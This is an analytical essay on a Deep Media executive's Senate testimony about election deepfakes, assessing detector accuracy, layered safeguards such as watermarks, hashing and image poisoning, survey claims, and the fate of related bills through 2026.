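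Gupta also said that Deep Media worked closely with the 16th Air Force, the Air Force's intelligence center NASIC and the Army, and that large technology companies, which he didn't name, were already deploying its detectors. The 2023 slides mention "commercial engagements" with Google and YouTube, which could mean anything from a trial to a permanent part of the upload process. When Blumenthal replied that the platforms were "not doing a very good job of it", Gupta agreed that they needed to use the technology more.

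He also claimed, without offering data, that for every deepfake people see on a platform, filters had already removed hundreds more. Taken literally, this would mean filters caught more than 99 percent of deepfakes, which is better than any figure Deep Media has given for its own detectors.

### Independent tests

Eleven days before the hearing, NPR (2024) published a test of several audio detectors. NPR cloned the voices of three of its reporters, had the clones repeat words from real radio stories, and tested the detectors on a roughly even mix of cloned and genuine clips. Pindrop Security's tool got all but three clips right. A tool called AI or Not got about half of them wrong, roughly the same as random guessing, and missed most of the fakes. Companies offered both tools to the public, and the results differed so much that a buyer can assume little about a detector without testing it.

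Researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later tested 16 leading open-source detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. In March 2025, Deep Media published a reply by Ofman, *Reevaluating Deepfake Detection Research*. Ofman argued that the results don't carry over to commercial detectors because these have larger private datasets and combine several models. The objection is reasonable, since tests of open-source detectors can't establish how well Deep Media's product works. But Ofman claimed "significantly higher accuracy" for commercial products without giving a figure, and agreed that the industry needs harder and more realistic tests.

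The Columbia Journalism Review was more pessimistic about detectors in a 2025 guide for journalists. It concluded that even the most advanced ones struggle with real-world accuracy, but saw some promise in narrower tools trained on one person's face and voice. Such tools could suit elections because presidents and senators appear in hours of genuine footage that can be used for training, though a city council candidate may not.

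Scores on fixed tests have continued to rise. In November 2026, the press release *Neural Defend ranked #1 in the world for audio deepfake detection* (Business Standard, 2026) announced that two of Neural Defend's models had each scored 99.93 percent on 4,524 audio clips, or about three mistakes per model, when the evaluation firm Podonos tested 28 systems. If a detector were that accurate on a million uploaded clips, of which 0.1 percent were fake, about 41 percent of the clips it flagged would be genuine, compared with 91 percent for a detector that was 99 percent accurate. But a score on a fixed set of clips can't establish how well a detector will work against people trying to evade it.

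## What Gupta asked Congress to do, and what followed

Because every detector makes mistakes, Gupta wanted Congress to require several imperfect safeguards at once, an approach he called "defense in depth". He listed metadata, watermarks, cryptographic hashing, AI detection and AI poisoning, and compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let less through when stacked. He gave the full list only aloud, and his written statement covers metadata, watermarks and detection. Deep Media's later written answer to Klobuchar also argues for defense in depth and discusses hashing, but neither document mentions poisoning.

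### The five layers

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when someone made it and with what software. In the written answer, Deep Media acknowledged that forgers can change or delete metadata, and that some genuine files never had any. Missing metadata is therefore weak evidence that a file is fake.

Watermarks are harder to remove, but the written answer describes two ways they can be lost. A forger can train an AI model to find and remove them, or ordinary compression can destroy them when people share the file. The second may have happened with the Biden robocall. ElevenLabs put a hidden watermark in its audio, but the version voters received no longer had it, according to NBC News Clone's *Senate hearing with deepfake experts tackles elections and sexual abuse*, a rewritten version of NBC's report. Phone lines carry a narrow range of frequencies, so the watermark may have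 been lost accidentally.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different code. If a campaign publishes the hash of a genuine video, anyone can check whether they have an exact copy. But platforms usually compress videos, so a compressed copy of the genuine video would fail the check just as a deepfake would. Deep Media acknowledges this in its answer and adds that somebody would have to maintain a trusted database of hashes for authentic media.

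Gupta's spoken explanation of hashing was confused. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said it was "invisible watermarks and a hash data base, kind of like NCMEC", but watermarking changes a file and hashing does not. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, shares hashes of known abuse images so that platforms can find copies. Such databases rely heavily on perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A cryptographic hash would miss those altered copies.

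Gupta then said that watermarking "really doesn't solve that much of a problem", and that Congress needed "cryptographic hashing: invisible watermarking". A senator could not have told from this which of three technologies a bill should require. The written answer is more useful because it treats watermarks and hashes separately.

Perceptual hashes would help platforms remove copies of a known deepfake but can't detect a new one. They can also miss small edits. The doctored rally photo that Klobuchar described, with "Defund the Police" signs added, might have had nearly the same perceptual hash as the original.

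The robocall was also hard to detect, even with a tool from ElevenLabs, the company whose software had made the voice. The tool estimated the probability that a clip was made with ElevenLabs software. PolitiFact tested a copy of the call obtained from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and got 2 percent, while Pindrop got 84 percent. PolitiFact couldn't explain its low result, but Fortune (2024) reported a possible reason. A moderator on an ElevenLabs support channel had said that the tool could recognize the company's audio only from the raw file, and at first researchers had only recordings of the phone call.

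### Poisoning and fake nudes

Gupta returned to AI poisoning when Hawley asked how to help girls whose classmates make fake nudes of them. He pointed out that people share these images on services such as WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption stops the company from scanning them. He suggested altering photos slightly when users upload them to Instagram, so that any attempt to make a nude from one "turns out as garbage".

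Researchers at MIT demonstrated a version of this in 2023 with PhotoGuard, a tool that makes invisible changes to an image so that some AI editors produce unrealistic results. But *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, showed that simple steps such as upscaling the image were enough to get around similar protections that artists use to stop AI from copying their style.

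They didn't test apps that make fake nudes, but the same weakness probably applies. Nobody can update the protection on a photo after someone downloads it, but that person can keep trying new tools. Poisoning on Instagram also wouldn't protect older photos or ones that a classmate takes. It might still deter a teenager who tries one app and gives up, but Gupta overstated its value when he told Hawley that poisoning "is that solution".

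It would help even less in elections, because years of photos and recordings of any major candidate are already online. This may be why Deep Media's written answer, which is about elections, leaves it out.

### Do the layers add up?

The case for combining safeguards depends on how often they fail together. If four safeguards each missed 30 percent of fakes independently, all four would miss the same fake less than 1 percent of the time. In the robocall, though, the failures were related. Playing the audio over a phone line removed some metadata and made detection harder, and the watermark was gone by the time voters heard it. A recording of the call would not have matched a cryptographic hash of the original file either.

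Gupta also didn't say what a platform should do when the layers give conflicting results. If it acts whenever any one layer flags content, the false alarms from all of them add up, but if it waits for several to match, it misses more fakes. I think defense in depth is still a sensible approach, but Congress couldn't have written it into law without deciding what platforms should do in these cases.

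### Licensing, bad actors and punishment

Blumenthal described a framework that he and Hawley had proposed, in which an independent body would license AI models and test them before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. It also included penalties and export controls. Blumenthal said he assumed all the witnesses would support something like it.

Gupta called it a good start but said, "We can't just say licensed generative AI companies and leave it at that." He wanted the rules to cover online platforms too, and thought the solution needed support from government, AI companies, platforms, journalists and detection companies. Covering platforms makes sense because someone using unlicensed software still needs a way to reach voters. But his list left out phone companies, which had carried the one election deepfake that everyone at the hearing was discussing. He later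 told Blumenthal that misinformation spread by phone and misinformation spread on platforms were "very different things".

Colman thought bad actors would ignore hashes as well as watermarks. Gupta answered with the Swiss cheese comparison and conceded that detection "by itself is not enough" either. Colman's objection is strongest against marks on AI-made media, which a forger has no reason to add, and weaker against marks on genuine media, since a campaign has good reason to mark its own videos. Deep Media said in its written answer that such marks work only if people apply them consistently, which would take widespread adoption and common standards.

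Blumenthal said, "I'm assuming that no one follows the rules, voluntarily," and told Gupta that people who broke them had to be punished. Gupta agreed and compared deepfakes to counterfeit currency, calling them "counterfeit truth". The comparison is a bit misleading, because many fake videos of politicians, including parodies, are legal to make. Klobuchar said that allowing for satire had been one of the difficulties in drafting her bill.

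Punishment also requires proof of who made a fake and why, which a detector's score doesn't provide. In the robocall case, emails and calling records were much more useful for establishing both.

### Who would pay?

Gupta described himself as "a believer in the free market" and made an economic case for regulation. He called deepfake fraud and misinformation a negative externality, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. He gave only the outline, but the full argument is roughly:

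1. People who make or host harmful deepfakes leave others to bear most of the damage, including fraud, misinformation and lost trust in real media.
2. They therefore make and host more of them than they would if they had to pay for that damage.
3. Regulation can make those responsible bear the cost.
4. Harmful deepfakes would then become less common, and the AI industry could grow safely.

The first step is convincing for fraud, where victims can count their losses. Damage to trust is much harder to price, and the experiments by Schiff and colleagues found no effect on trust in the media. The bigger gap is in the third step. Neither Gupta's written statement, which calls for "smart regulation and industry collaboration", nor his spoken testimony identified who should pay or by what means. There are at least three candidates:

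- **The person who makes the deepfake** could pay fines or damages. This puts the cost on the right person, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or, like Kramer, unwilling to pay.
- **The AI company** could pay through liability or a tax on what its software produces. A flat tax would charge as much for a harmless translation as for a smear, and there may be nobody to collect it from when the software is free and open-source.
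- **The platform** could pay through lawsuits, which Hawley favored. Platforms have money and control what spreads, but fear of a huge verdict could lead them to remove anything a detector flags, including genuine recordings.

Requiring platforms to use detectors would be a different policy. A platform would pay for the detector whether or not it worked, and could then argue that it had done its duty. If the platform had to pay for the harm deepfakes cause, it would have a reason to find out which detectors work.

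### The "market-driven" approach

Colman had told the senators that Taiwan, Singapore and even China were ahead of the United States in regulating deepfakes. Gupta warned against copying China. He cited a book by Bradford, a Columbia law professor, that distinguishes China's state-driven approach from Europe's rights-driven one and America's market-driven one, and he preferred America's. He did not name any Chinese rule he objected to. That omission matters because China also requires labels on AI-made media, and two of Gupta's own five layers are ways of labeling it.

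He also told Blumenthal that a market-driven approach was "not dissimilar" to the legislation the senators had proposed. That is hard to reconcile with their framework, which would require a company to get a license before releasing a model. A law that made companies liable for harm and let them decide how to prevent it would fit his description better.

### The Maryland survey

Gupta told Hirono that informed voters showed wide bipartisan support for federal regulation, and added, "I believe it's 89 percent support, across the board." He was citing a University of Maryland survey, which Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. An online panel of 3,610 registered voters read a briefing on each policy and rated arguments for and against it before giving a final recommendation.

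None of the nine policies had 89 percent support. The range was 72 to 86 percent:

| Policy | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% |

Gupta may have been remembering a different kind of result. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives the full questions, 89.5 percent of respondents found one argument for labeling deepfakes convincing, and 88.5 percent found another convincing. But respondents could find an argument convincing without supporting the policy, and 53 percent were also convinced by an argument that labeling would violate free speech.

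His broader point was right and has held up. When the university repeated the survey with 1,202 adults in mid-2025, 80 percent supported the campaign-ad ban and 80 percent supported labels, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both surveys used people who had signed up for online panels and may not represent the public perfectly, but that probably doesn't account for majorities this large.

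The survey gives less support to Gupta's own proposals, because Kull and colleagues did not ask about hashing, poisoning, detection on platforms or military funding. Gupta also recommended the survey when Whitehouse asked for a good source on gaps in the criminal law, which an opinion poll cannot identify.

### Military funding and the company's interest

Gupta asked Congress to fund the military and intelligence agencies "properly" so that they could adopt detection technology. If the government can't tell what is real, he said, "then we have a really big problem." He didn't suggest an amount or say how agencies should choose between products.

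Good detectors are needed, though more in some cases than others. Colman described a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that he said had briefly wiped $100 billion off the stock market. Officials could disprove that image by looking at the building. An analyst with a video of an attack in another country may have only the file to go on, so a good detector would help them much more.

Deep Media already had military contracts, so Gupta was asking Congress to give more money to his own customers. His other main requests would also have helped the company, because defense in depth includes detection and he wanted platforms to use his technology more.

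Even so, Congress had good reasons to hear from vendors. They see how people make fakes and how ordinary file sharing defeats safeguards, which is why Deep Media's answer to Klobuchar was useful. Competitors also have an incentive to point out weaknesses in each other's methods, as Colman did with watermarks. But vendors are much less useful as judges of how well their own products work, so the subcommittee needed independent tests.

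### The press and the bills

Courthouse News Service gave Gupta's policy advice considerable space in its coverage of the hearing. It reported his views on licensing, hashing and poisoning, but described poisoning as a way to make images useless when AI models scrape them. Gupta had meant the narrower aim of spoiling attempts to edit a particular photo. TechTarget's *Lawmakers concerned about deepfake AI's election impact* quoted the other three witnesses but not him. Stars and Stripes (2024) picked up Ahmed's proposal for a public database.

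Blumenthal and Hawley wanted votes and said several bipartisan bills were ready. *Senate Judiciary Committee Explores Deepfakes* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists three. The table also includes the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

| Proposal | What it would do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates | The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024; sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 |
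| NO FAKES Act | Give people control over AI copies of their voice and likeness | Sponsors introduced it in July 2024 and again in April 2025 |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Stop companies from using Section 230, which shields online services from liability for users' posts, in cases about generative AI | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | License and test AI models under an independent body | The two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025 |

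None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, though a lack of public support was not the obstacle. FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections* reported that Rules Committee members disagreed, mostly along party lines, about how far the government should regulate deceptive political content, but agreed that some action was necessary in a narrow set of dangerous cases. By August 2025 the campaign-ad ban and mandatory labels were still proposals, and the White House had published an AI plan that opposed regulation.

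Congress moved faster on the sexual images that had worried Hawley. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a job well suited to hashing. The act neither requires poisoning nor gives victims the new right to sue that Hawley had asked for.

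Senators were still hearing testimony about deepfakes in July 2026, when Ferraro (2026) told the Senate Aging Committee that criminals use fakes of trusted people to deceive victims. Any of the reintroduced bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse again.
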